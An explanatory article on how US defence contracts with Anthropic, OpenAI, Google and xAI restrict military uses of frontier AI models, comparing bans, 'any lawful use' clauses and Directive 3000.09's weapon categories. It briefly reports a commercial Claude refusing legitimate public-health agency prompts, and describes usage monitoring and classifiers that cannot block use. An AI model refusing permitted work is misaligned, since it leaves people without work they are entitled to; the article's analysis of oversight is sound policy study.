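# Usage restrictions in government contracts for frontier AI models: autonomous weapons, defensive and offensive use, and who interprets the terms

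## What is a usage restriction in a defence contract?

A usage restriction is a contract term that forbids a particular use of a product or sets conditions on it. Such terms are common in software licences, which may forbid customers to resell or reverse-engineer a program. They became contentious in defence when the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models began selling them to armed forces but ruled out some uses the armed forces might want. For example, a developer may license a model to a defence ministry for sorting intelligence reports, on condition that nobody uses it to let a weapon choose its own targets. Most of these contracts involve one or more of four American companies: Anthropic, which makes Claude; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Google, which makes Gemini; and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which makes Grok. The customer is usually the US Department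 of Defense (the Pentagon), which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025.

### Frontier models and what armed forces do with them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. The models at issue here are large language models, which learn from patterns in vast amounts of text to summarise, translate, answer questions and write computer code. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), the filing that opened its lawsuit against the Pentagon, says that when a customer connects Claude to other software, the model can also look things up, run code and carry out long tasks that it plans itself. Developers call this "agentic" use. Anthropic concedes in the same filing that models make mistakes. They draw each answer from a probability distribution, so the same question asked twice can produce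 different answers, and a wrong answer may sound as confident as a right one.

The restrictions apply to uses because frontier models are general-purpose. A company that sells missiles knows what its customer will do with them, but a model that summarises maintenance manuals can summarise intercepted phone calls just as well, without modification. A developer that objects only to the second use therefore has to restrict it in the contract.

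The Pentagon has not published a full list of what it does with frontier models. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Anthropic names intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation, operational planning and cyber operations among the uses of Claude. Common Dreams, citing the Washington Post, reported that the Maven Smart System, a military data platform built by the software company Palantir and containing Claude, helped American commanders select 1,000 targets in Iran during the first 24 hours of the 2026 war. The Congressional Research Service also cites reports that Claude was used in the January 2026 operation to capture the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. The best-known usage restriction forbids using a model in an autonomous weapon system, meaning a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage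 targets without further human intervention. As of April 2026, the Congressional Research Service knew of no public evidence that the Pentagon was running any frontier model in such a system.

### Training, monitoring and promises

Three things can prevent an unwanted use of a model: its training, software that monitors its inputs and outputs, and a promise by the customer. Public debate tends to group them together as "guardrails" or "safeguards". The fullest official account of how they differ in military use is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the August ruling in Anthropic's lawsuit.

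A developer can train a model to decline certain requests, and those refusals happen wherever the model runs, even if the company is not monitoring its use. This training is imprecise, because the model has only the text in front of it and cannot check who is asking or why. In 2025, staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, found that the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of their prompts. Anthropic then worked with the government and its commercial partners to fix the problem. Anthropic also trains separate models, called Claude Gov, for national security customers, and describes them as less prone to refuse work on classified documents, military operations or threat analysis.

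Software that runs alongside the commercial version of Claude monitors its use in real time. It can detect activity that Anthropic considers harmful and, in some cases, intervene. Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, staff who suspect a violation may also warn a customer, slow its access or cut it off. Monitoring on Claude Gov is much more limited. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the software records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the software cannot block anything.

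In the strict sense, a usage restriction is only a contractual promise by the customer not to use the model for certain purposes. The promise does not change the model itself. If the customer breaks it, the developer can complain, sue or stop supplying the model, as with any broken contract. The court found that Anthropic's policy for Pentagon work is "a purely contractual limit" which the company cannot enforce by technical means.

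The three do not always match. A model may refuse work that is part of the customer's job, as happened at the public health agency, or do work that the contract forbids. The parties can also negotiate over the training itself. Two documents obtained for The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* indicated that the Pentagon had asked OpenAI to minimise its model's refusals. The Pentagon and OpenAI both replied that these were drafts released by mistake and that the final contract contained no such provision. Even as a draft, the request illustrates that a customer with no written restrictions would still have to deal with the model's trained behaviour.

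### How a developer's policy reaches the Pentagon

Developers publish their general rules in a usage policy, which lists what customers may and may not do with the models. Anthropic's policy applies to anyone who submits inputs to its products, and it expressly includes people who use Claude through a cloud provider, a reseller or another company's software. This matters in defence because, for some time, the Pentagon got access to Claude through Anthropic's customers.

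Anthropic supplied its models to the government through other companies before it signed an agreement directly with the Pentagon. In 2024 it placed two models on marketplaces that Amazon Web Services, the cloud company, runs for American intelligence agencies and other government users, according to its announcement *Expanding access to Claude for government*. That November it joined Palantir and Amazon in offering Claude to defence and intelligence agencies on Palantir's platform, with Amazon hosting it, according to the news report *Anthropic teams up with Palantir and AWS to sell AI*. The Pentagon has used Claude Gov through such partner platforms since March 2025. Anthropic signed its first direct agreement with the Pentagon's AI office in the summer of 2025.

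Under a direct agreement, the government accepts the developer's terms or negotiates different ones. On the indirect routes, a prime contractor (the company that contracts directly with the government) or a platform company accepts the usage policy, and the restriction reaches the soldier using the model only if each contract along the chain passes it on. If something goes wrong, the developer would normally have a complaint against its business partner, not the government. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, described this arrangement in a March 2026 memorandum that referred to Anthropic's "existing contract with our Prime contractor". A model can also be available on several platforms at once, each with its own paperwork. When it announced new AI contracts in 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office listed the Army's language-model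 workspace, the Advana analytics platform and the Maven Smart System as places where staff could already use commercial models (CDAO, 2025).

### Other transaction agreements and the July 2025 awards

The form of the contract affects how far the parties can negotiate its terms. In ordinary procurement, a federal agency follows the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which sets the rules for inviting and comparing bids and supplies many of the contract's clauses, so much of the text is standard. A vendor can still keep its own licence terms in some cases, because the rules let agencies buy commercial software under its usual licence where federal law permits.

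An other transaction agreement falls outside most of those rules. Congress authorised the Pentagon to use these agreements partly to attract companies that would not accept the usual paperwork. For a prototype, the Pentagon can generally use one if a firm that does little traditional defence work takes a significant part, or if private parties pay at least a third of the cost. The two sides negotiate most of the terms themselves, including those on intellectual property, data and permitted use, so the developer can propose its usage policy and the government can ask the developer to drop it. If the Pentagon chose the company competitively and the prototype succeeds, it may award a production contract without holding a new competition. *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (Business Law Today, 2026) says that tension between the Pentagon and AI developers over the scope of use and intellectual property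 emerged in the last quarter of 2025.

The main agreements were in place by then. On 14 July 2025 CDAO announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI for prototype work, each with a ceiling of $200 million. The ceiling is the most the Pentagon may spend under each agreement, not a sum it has promised to pay. The announcement gave no term for any of the four agreements, but according to the district court, Anthropic's was to run for two years. The stated aim was to develop agentic uses of AI across warfighting, intelligence and the Pentagon's business systems.

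The Intercept obtained more than 400 heavily redacted pages of contract papers through a lawsuit. They describe an arrangement closer to a working partnership than a software sale. All four companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The Pentagon could brief the companies on missions and threats. The companies were to report on how their models performed, comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy, forecast the risks of coming models and take part in simulated crises. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, told The Intercept that companies reporting on the risks of their own products have a conflict of interest.

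The papers also list "autonomous systems" among the areas in which the companies would refine their models. Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, took this as a reason to doubt the limits that Anthropic and OpenAI say they place on military use. The phrase is weaker evidence than she suggests, because an autonomous system may be a supply drone or a program that patches computer networks, and a company can work on either while refusing to let its model fire a weapon. The papers do show that the developers knew they were working for the Pentagon's combat side as well as its administrative side.

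### How the developers' own rules loosened

A few years earlier, at least two of these companies had ruled such work out. Google was the first. In 2018, after an outcry over its part in Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, it let the contract lapse and promised not to develop weapons or certain kinds of surveillance (EPIC, *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles*, 2025). Google listed these commitments in its published principles under the title "AI applications we will not pursue", then removed them on 4 February 2025, two weeks into Donald Trump's second term as president. In response to reporters' questions, a spokesperson pointed to a company blog post, which argued that "democracies should lead in AI development" (Love, Solon and Alba, *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*, 2025).

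OpenAI had changed its usage policy a year earlier. Until 10 January 2024 the policy banned activity with a high risk of physical harm, including "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The new version told users not to harm themselves or others and still banned developing or using weapons, but it dropped the reference to military work, as The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) first reported. OpenAI said that it wanted rules that were easier to remember, and that some national security work suited its mission, such as building cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, said the narrower wording allowed OpenAI to support the infrastructure of a military operation as long as nobody counted that infrastructure as a weapon. Khlaaf, then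 at the security firm Trail of Bits, thought the policy's emphasis had shifted from safety to compliance with the law. The same issue arose in 2026, when the Pentagon insisted that the law should be the only limit. The old ban may not have restrained much in practice. In 2023 OpenAI had declined to tell The Intercept whether it would enforce the ban.

Anthropic instead kept its general ban on weapons work and wrote exceptions for chosen government customers. The first, in 2024, allowed selected agencies to use Claude for legally authorised analysis of foreign intelligence, for instance to uncover sabotage campaigns or warn of military activity. The bans on weapons design and use, disinformation, censorship and malicious cyber operations remained. According to Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy*, the company decides who qualifies by considering the agency's legal powers, independent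 oversight and willingness to keep talking to Anthropic, as well as the model's suitability for the task and the protections against misuse. The exceptions later grew, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that by January 2026 the policy the Pentagon's platform partners had accepted also permitted offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. Mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare had been prohibited throughout.

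All three companies therefore ended up closer to the military than they had begun, but only OpenAI and Google changed their public rules in ways that showed this, and anyone could compare the old and new versions. Anthropic's public policy still forbids work on targeting and fire control. It doesn't show what the company had allowed the Pentagon to do, because those permissions are in contracts.

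The two remaining prohibitions led to the dispute of 2026. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept an any-lawful-use clause, which would let it use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic agreed except on lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a finding that shuts a supplier out of sensitive contracts. OpenAI, Google and xAI reached their own agreements for the Pentagon's classified networks. Anthropic sued in two courts. It won in the California district court in August, but in September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld its exclusion under a separate statute. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear that case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC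 v. United States Department of War* still listed it as open in November.

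## Which uses do the contracts forbid, and what does "any lawful use" change?

Anthropic's terms for Pentagon work forbade two uses outright. OpenAI and Google later accepted clauses on the same subjects, but OpenAI's depend largely on what the law requires, and Google's on how much human oversight there is. According to one press report, xAI accepted no limit beyond the law. Neither the companies nor the government has published a complete contract, so outsiders must rely on court findings, a company web page, press reports and several hundred heavily redacted pages.

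### Anthropic's two bans

The usage policy that governed the Pentagon's work with Claude is not public. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described its two lasting prohibitions as covering "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". Anthropic has worded both differently. Its complaint, as quoted by Lawfare, refers to "surveillance of Americans en masse". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote of "mass domestic surveillance" and "fully autonomous weapons" in his *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), and defined the weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely" when selecting and engaging targets. These wordings overlap but differ in scope. For instance, surveillance of Americans living abroad is not domestic, and a drone that jams enemy radios without human control is autonomous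 but not lethal. Only the policy's definitions, if it has any, could show whether it forbids such uses.

On their own, the two bans did not cover foreign intelligence, surveillance of a single American suspect, or weapons whose operator approves each attack. Amodei called the partly autonomous weapons used in Ukraine vital and thought fully autonomous ones might one day be critical to national defence. He objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly because current models are too unreliable. He rejected mass domestic surveillance, even where it is legal, as incompatible with democratic values. Better models might remove the reliability objection, but they would make his objection to surveillance more pressing.

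Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* of 27 February made clear that the company otherwise accepted the Pentagon's general rule. The two sides disagreed over whether the rule could have any exceptions.

### The memorandum of 9 January 2026

The Pentagon demanded "any lawful use" terms from Anthropic before they became general policy. In autumn 2025 the two sides were discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform. According to the district court, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and to let the department, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses".

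Defense Secretary Hegseth extended the demand to all suppliers in a memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026). He wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment 180 days, until 8 July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services. The memorandum does not include the standard clause or explain what counts as lawful.

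Hegseth's main argument was speed. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment is the degree to which a model behaves as people intend. Officials gave a more practical reason in Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma*, saying that the military cannot argue with a supplier about individual uses, before or after the fact. There is a good case for a uniform rule, because the law applies equally to every supplier's product, and an officer who works with several models would otherwise have to remember which uses each company had forbidden.

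Two other instructions in the memorandum affect how stable that rule is. Hegseth created a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive non-statutory requirements, and he told the Pentagon's AI office to bring existing AI policy into line with his directions. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapon systems, is one such requirement. Hegseth did not mention it, and the board may never touch it, but the Pentagon can rewrite the directive even if a developer selling to it relies on the directive for protection.

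The General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, has drafted a clause that would extend the lawful-use standard to civilian contracts. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, writes in *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026) that the clause would also bar AI systems from refusing requests on the basis of a supplier's "discretionary policies".

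### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

When OpenAI won its first Pentagon contract in June 2025, a company official told Breaking Defense (2025) that every use had to fit OpenAI's usage policies, "which prohibit its use for the development or use of weapons". By contrast, the agreement it signed on 27 February 2026, for classified networks, allows the Pentagon to use the system "for all lawful purposes", provided that the use fits applicable law, operational requirements and "well-established safety and oversight protocols". OpenAI published two paragraphs of the agreement, including these terms, the next day in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026).

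Under the agreement, the Pentagon may not use the system "to independently direct autonomous weapons" if a "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". It also may not let the system make other high-stakes decisions that the same authorities reserve for a person. The agreement cites Directive 3000.09, including its date of 25 January 2023, for the rule that AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems must pass rigorous testing before deployment. In intelligence work, the handling of private information must comply with the Fourth Amendment, which protects people from unreasonable searches, and with a list of surveillance laws and orders. The agreement rules out "unconstrained monitoring" of the private information of U.S. persons (broadly, citizens and permanent residents), "as consistent with these authorities". It also bars the system's use in domestic policing, except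 where the law lets the military take part.

Critics found the surveillance terms vague, and on 2 March OpenAI published two additional sentences. The first bars the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system for "domestic surveillance" of U.S. persons or nationals, "consistent with applicable laws". In the second, the Pentagon accepts that this rules out deliberate tracking or monitoring, including "through the procurement or use of commercially acquired" personal information. The Intercept (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also announced that the Pentagon had promised not to let its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, use the service. Neither published sentence contains that promise. According to OpenAI, serving those agencies would require a new agreement.

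OpenAI's summaries describe stricter limits than the clauses set. A spokesperson told The Intercept that the signed agreement allows no use of OpenAI's technology to direct autonomous weapons, but the published clause forbids this only where a law or policy requires human control.

The papers released under freedom of information law do not resolve the discrepancy. Only OpenAI's set includes an amendment for classified networks, and in September 2026 The Intercept was still waiting for the other companies' equivalents. The readable parts of the amendment show that OpenAI's engineers may work inside combatant commands, the headquarters that run American military operations. The government blacked out the entire oversight section. Neither of The Intercept's two accounts of the release quotes any of the clauses OpenAI published, so the papers do not yet confirm them.

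Another problem with the release is that its readable clauses may not have been signed. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that when reporters asked about the document that sought few refusals from OpenAI's model, a government lawyer confirmed it as the signed contract, withdrew the confirmation within hours, and days later called the document a non-final version. The Intercept had requested only final documents, and none of the pages is marked as a draft.

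The public knows Google's terms through press reports. The Next Web reported that Google confirmed a deal on 28 April letting the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". The deal amended Google's existing $200 million contract, according to eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* (2026). The Information, a technology news site, obtained some of the wording, which The Jerusalem Post repeated. The parties agreed that Gemini "should not be used for" mass surveillance at home or for autonomous weapons. The clause expressly counts "target selection" as part of the weapons use, and it ends with the qualification "without appropriate human oversight and control". Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) noted that Google also agreed to adjust its safety settings when the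 government asks. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, publicly complained that his employer could not veto any use and had settled for "aspirational language with no legal restrictions".

There is even less evidence about xAI's terms. In February an administration official told Axios that one company had accepted "all lawful use" at every level of classification. Another source identified the company as xAI, which did not respond to questions. No contract text has been published. According to the same report, xAI was the only frontier developer to bid as such in a Pentagon contest for autonomous drone software. OpenAI took a limited part, offering to turn spoken commands into digital instructions but not to control drones, integrate weapons or select targets. A company can evidently decline particular projects whatever its general terms allow, but declining gives it no control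 over how the customer uses a model it has already delivered.

On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies for its classified networks: SpaceX (which by then owned xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* states the purpose as "lawful operational use" but gives no other terms. Oracle (2026) described its deal as "for lawful use". Without the contracts, it is impossible to tell whether "operational" narrows the permitted uses. Several of the eight mainly sell chips or cloud computing, so some of the agreements may cover hosting other companies' models.

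Senator Elizabeth Warren asked Hegseth for the full texts in July. She also asked whether all eight companies had the same terms, whether OpenAI's had changed since February, and whether the Pentagon had offered any company narrower language that it had not offered Anthropic (Warren, 2026). She wrote that the Pentagon had so far told Congress nothing of substance about the contracts beyond the standard of lawful operational use.

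The known terms compare as follows.

| Term | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General permission | All lawful uses except the two bans (its 2026 offer) | "All lawful purposes" | "Any lawful government purpose" | "All lawful use" |
| Autonomous weapons | Banned | Forbidden where law or policy requires human control | "Should not be used" without appropriate human oversight and control | No limit reported |
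| Surveillance of Americans | Banned if on a mass scale | No intentional domestic surveillance, even with bought data, "consistent with applicable laws" | "Should not be used" for mass surveillance; the oversight condition may apply here too | No limit reported |
| Other limits | Dropped in the 2026 offer | High-stakes decisions reserved for humans; domestic policing, with exceptions | None reported | None reported |
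| Source of the wording | Court findings and company statements | Extracts chosen by the company | Press reports; Google confirmed the deal | Unnamed sources |

### Bans, lawful-use clauses and conditions

A lawful-use clause permits whatever the law allows at the time, whereas a ban forbids specific conduct even if the law allows it. The Pentagon agreed to Anthropic's ban on lethal autonomous warfare, and that ban would still have applied if Congress had passed a statute approving such weapons. Under a lawful-use clause, the same statute would immediately permit the use.

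The difference is large in national security because the law leaves so much unrestricted. The essay *On AI Red Lines in Defense Contracts* argues that "all lawful purposes" includes nearly everything, since only a few statutes limit the military's choice of weapons. Warren points out that no law forbids the Pentagon to use lethal autonomous weapons in war. General rules on the use of force still apply, so a commander could not lawfully send such a weapon to attack civilians. Those rules govern what the weapon does, whereas Anthropic's ban would have applied even to a legal attack.

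A lawful-use clause can also become stricter when the law changes. If Congress outlawed autonomous weapons next year, the Pentagon would lose the right to use xAI's model in them, and the contract would not need to be renegotiated. A list of two bans does not expand this way, and a developer may not foresee the use that turns out to matter most. The clause therefore suits someone who trusts legislators to keep up with the technology, and Amodei complained that they had not.

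OpenAI's weapons clause forbids using its model to direct autonomous weapons only where a law or policy already requires human control. Everywhere else, the contract's general permission applies, so the Pentagon may do whatever it could have done under a clause that only required lawful use. For example, if Pentagon policy is all that requires human control of a drone that could choose and attack targets without an operator, the Pentagon can remove the restriction by changing that policy. The contract would then permit the use from that day, without anyone amending it or asking OpenAI.

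Jeremy Howard and Luke Versweyveld of the AI research company Answer.AI examined the published text phrase by phrase in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (2026) and reached much the same conclusion. They quote Charlie Bullock of the research institute LawAI, who noted that the Pentagon can "change its own policies whenever it wants". Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, agreed with an OpenAI employee who called the additional wording mostly "window dressing".

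That goes slightly too far, because the clause adds a remedy. A software supplier ordinarily has no right to object when the military breaks its own directive. Under this contract, breaching the directive's rule on human control would also break a promise to OpenAI, and OpenAI maintains that it could then terminate the contract. But the remedy lasts only as long as the policy, and it applies only if the model directs the weapon "independently", which excludes a model that proposes targets for an officer to approve, however quickly the officer approves them.

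Google's clause does not refer to the law, so it could restrict a lawful use, which OpenAI's weapons clause cannot. But it uses "should not", which a reader may take as a recommendation because contract drafters normally write "shall not" for an obligation. Google's lawyers could reply that the parties agreed to the sentence and must have meant something by it. Even so, the clause's final qualification would permit an autonomous weapon under "appropriate" human oversight, and the reported wording does not define "appropriate".

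### Can a contract fix the law at a date?

OpenAI says on its web page that later changes in law or policy would not loosen its terms, because the contract refers to the relevant laws and policies "as they exist today". Katrina Mulligan, who leads the company's national security partnerships, was asked on social media whether "applicable law" meant the law at signing or at the time of use. She replied that OpenAI intended "the law applicable at the time the contract is signed".

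Howard and Versweyveld answer that American courts would not read the words that way. They cite *Louisville & Nashville Railroad v. Mottley* (1911). The railroad had given a couple free travel for life in 1871 to settle an injury claim. Congress banned free passes in 1906, and the Supreme Court held that the railroad no longer had to honour its promise. They also cite *United States v. Winstar* (1996). During a banking crisis, regulators had promised favourable accounting rules to healthy savings banks that took over failing ones, and Congress then abolished those rules. The banks' contracts required them to obey "all applicable statutes", and the Court took this to include statutes passed later.

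These cases establish that a contract cannot stop Congress from changing the law. But OpenAI only needs the Pentagon to have promised to follow a 2023 standard when using the company's models. If the Pentagon relaxed its directive, it could comply with both the new directive and the old promise by keeping those models out of the newly permitted weapons. The railroad in *Mottley* had no such option, because the new law forbade what the railroad had promised to do. The precedents therefore do not rule out a promise tied to the standard in force on a particular date.

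The published text is a more serious problem for OpenAI. The only dated reference is to Directive 3000.09, in a sentence about testing that Howard and Versweyveld read as describing existing policy rather than promising anything. The clause that restricts autonomous weapons refers to "law, regulation, or Department policy" and gives no date. Tillipman is more cautious because unpublished parts of the agreement might explain how the freeze works. But OpenAI had good reason to publish its strongest wording, and when a user asked Altman which provision fixed the law, Mulligan replied with this passage.

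International investment agreements sometimes contain a freezing clause (or stabilisation clause), under which only the law in force on the day of signing governs the deal. Howard and Versweyveld doubt that a court would enforce such a clause against the American government, and the experts they consulted could not recall one in its procurement contracts. A developer could more simply copy the rule it cares about into the contract. A sentence requiring a named officer to approve each attack would still apply if the directive changed, but it would also be the kind of usage restriction that Hegseth told his officials to remove.

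### Bought data as a test case

Surveillance is the clearest example of conduct that the law may permit but a contractual ban would not. An American agency generally needs a court's approval to wiretap someone inside the United States, but it often doesn't need approval to buy information that a company has already collected. According to Amodei, the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and legal experts made the same point to Fortune (2026). Warren writes that the Pentagon regularly acquires large commercial datasets containing Americans' personal data.

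Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, a guest post by anonymous readers who consulted a national security lawyer, explains why language models make lawful surveillance a greater risk. It finds one main legal limit, on certain phone location data. Otherwise, people have been protected mainly because no agency could afford to employ enough staff to read everyone's messages. An AI model could read them all and, in the post's example, score each citizen's presumed loyalty.

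Suppose a Pentagon office buys the browsing histories of ten million Americans and uses a model to score each person's loyalty, and no statute forbids the purchase or the analysis. A contract that requires only that uses be lawful would allow the project, but Anthropic's surveillance ban would forbid it. Anthropic would clearly count the project as surveillance, since Amodei used this practice to explain the ban, though the Pentagon could argue that analysing purchased records is not "surveillance".

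OpenAI's first text would probably have allowed it too. The office would have to comply with the Fourth Amendment and the listed surveillance laws, and we are assuming that it does. The text prohibits "unconstrained monitoring" only "as consistent with these authorities", which is hard to read as forbidding something the authorities allow. The Astral Codex Ten analysis, written before the contract was amended, found nothing in the contract to prevent such a use.

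The March amendment changes the answer, though how securely is debatable. It begins "Consistent with applicable laws", which Tillipman reads as a reference to authorities that the Pentagon itself interprets, not as an independent prohibition. On her reading, lawful analysis of bought data might still be allowed. The second new sentence is evidence against that, because it expressly includes commercially acquired information, which is usually lawful to buy. The parties would have had little reason to mention such information if the amendment forbade only unlawful surveillance. Courts generally prefer a reading that gives every phrase some effect, so OpenAI would have a good argument that the loyalty scores breach the contract. In this one area, OpenAI's published terms appear to go beyond the law. They are also broader than Anthropic's in one respect, because they do not require the surveillance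 to be on a mass scale and could protect a single person.

The word "intentionally" creates a different gap. Scoring ten million Americans would plainly be intentional, but an office might instead ask the model to find a foreign spy network in the same data, and the model might profile thousands of Americans along the way. Tillipman points out that the published terms do not define domestic surveillance, so the parties could disagree over whether such by-products count. According to the district court, Anthropic had raised a similar risk in its talks with the Pentagon, warning that Claude might collect more information about U.S. persons than the user intended. A ban based on the user's purpose might not cover that case, though one based on the result would.

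The answer is least certain under Google's reported clause. If the human oversight condition covers surveillance as well as weapons, the office could appoint an official to review the scores and claim to have met it. If the condition covers only weapons, mass surveillance "should not" happen at all, and the question is again how binding "should not" is.

The disagreement extends to the meaning of "surveillance". OpenAI wrote that the Pentagon clearly considered mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans for it. Tech Policy Press inferred from Hegseth's refusal to accept Anthropic's ban that the government must think such surveillance is sometimes legal. The refusal is weak evidence of any plan, because the Pentagon objected on principle to limits set by a supplier. Both accounts could be accurate if people mean different things by the term. According to Astral Codex Ten, officials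 reserve "mass domestic surveillance" for searching databases in bulk and use milder words, such as "gathering", for building them. An official could then sincerely promise never to conduct mass surveillance and still approve the purchase of ten million browsing histories.

### OpenAI's case for several layers

OpenAI argues that a developer that controls how its model runs can protect its limits on use better than one that has only a strict promise. It claims its agreement has "more guardrails than any previous agreement for classified AI deployments, including Anthropic's". The model runs only in the cloud, and OpenAI operates what it calls a safety stack, which includes programs called classifiers that detect forbidden requests. Engineers and safety researchers with security clearances stay involved, and the contract and existing law provide further protection. OpenAI says other developers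 weakened their technical safeguards for national security customers and relied on usage policies.

The comparison has merit because Anthropic could neither see what the Pentagon asked Claude nor block a request. A classifier that stopped the loyalty-scoring project would protect the ten million people better than a ban nobody could check, and it would work whichever reading of the March amendment is correct.

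The argument depends on whether OpenAI may block a use that the law permits. The company states that it retains "full discretion" over the safety stack but has not published the clause that grants it. Tillipman asks which would prevail if the safety stack blocked something that the lawful-use clause allowed, and she infers the Pentagon's probable answer from Hegseth's call for models without usage policy constraints. She also quotes Altman telling his staff that he hoped OpenAI would have the best models and that the government would work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them". His remarks suggest that he was counting on commercial strength at least as much as on a contractual right.

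Restricting the model to the cloud also gives partial protection against fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI reasons that such a weapon needs a model running on board, which the agreement does not provide. A guest post on Astral Codex Ten argues in reply that a model in a data centre could steer a drone over a communications link, as a human pilot does. OpenAI's point holds for a weapon that has to keep working after an enemy jams its link, but the model's location makes little difference if the connection is reliable.

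OpenAI compared its technical layers with Anthropic's ban, but a developer could ask for both a ban that holds whatever the law permits and classifiers to help enforce it. Google's reported agreement comes closer to having neither, since its limits use the word "should" and Google has to adjust its filters when the government asks.

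## What makes a weapon autonomous?

The known contract clauses on weapons all depend on the word "autonomous", but none of the published wording defines it. The usual reference is the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, which OpenAI's agreement cites. The Pentagon wrote it for its own engineers and commanders, and it classifies weapons by who chooses the target, regardless of how advanced the software is.

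### The Pentagon's three categories

Under the directive, an autonomous weapon is one that can select and engage targets by itself once activated. Selecting means identifying a particular target or group of targets for attack, and engaging means attacking it. For example, an operator might send such a weapon towards a stretch of coast without knowing which boat it will hit.

A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only what an operator has selected. Its software may still find and track possible targets, alert the operator to them, rank the chosen ones, time the shot and steer the missile in its last seconds. A "fire and forget" missile is semi-autonomous because a person picks the target before launch, even though nobody guides the missile afterward.

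An operator-supervised weapon chooses and attacks targets by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The Pentagon counts this as a type of autonomous weapon, so the power to stop an attack does not make a weapon semi-autonomous. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), however, equates autonomous weapons with "full autonomy" and a human "out of the loop", then contrasts them with supervised weapons, which have a human "on the loop". A contract's ban on "fully autonomous" weapons could therefore cover supervised ones or not, depending on which document the reader consults.

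The line between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons is also unclear, because an operator may select a "specific target group" instead of a single target. The directive gives the example of a particular formation of enemy tanks, and rules out a general class such as every tank of one model. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes a borderline case. A brigade launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives. The directive does not settle whether drones that then hunt for individual tanks are attacking the group the operator selected or choosing new targets.

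It is also unclear whether a weapon counts as autonomous because of its abilities or its orders. According to Just Security, Anduril's Altius drones could plausibly carry out a whole attack alone, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must make the final decision to strike. The directive's wording supports both views, since it defines an autonomous weapon as one that "can" select targets and a semi-autonomous weapon as one "intended" to attack only what an operator selected. Outsiders can rarely tell which mode a weapon was in. A 2021 report to the UN Security Council described the possible use of Turkish Kargu-2 drones against retreating forces in Libya without a data link to an operator. Some analysts called the drone fully autonomous, but its manufacturer disputed this. A developer faces the same difficulty, since new orders could make a permitted weapon forbidden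 without any change to its hardware.

### Conditions and senior review

The directive sets conditions on these weapons but bans none of them. For most autonomous weapons, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-ranking military officer, must approve the project before formal development. A second approval is required before the weapon enters service, from the under secretary for policy, the vice chairman, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment. They review the test results and the legal review, and check, among other things, that the weapon stays within the time and area its commander intended, and that it breaks off or requests further instructions if it can't.

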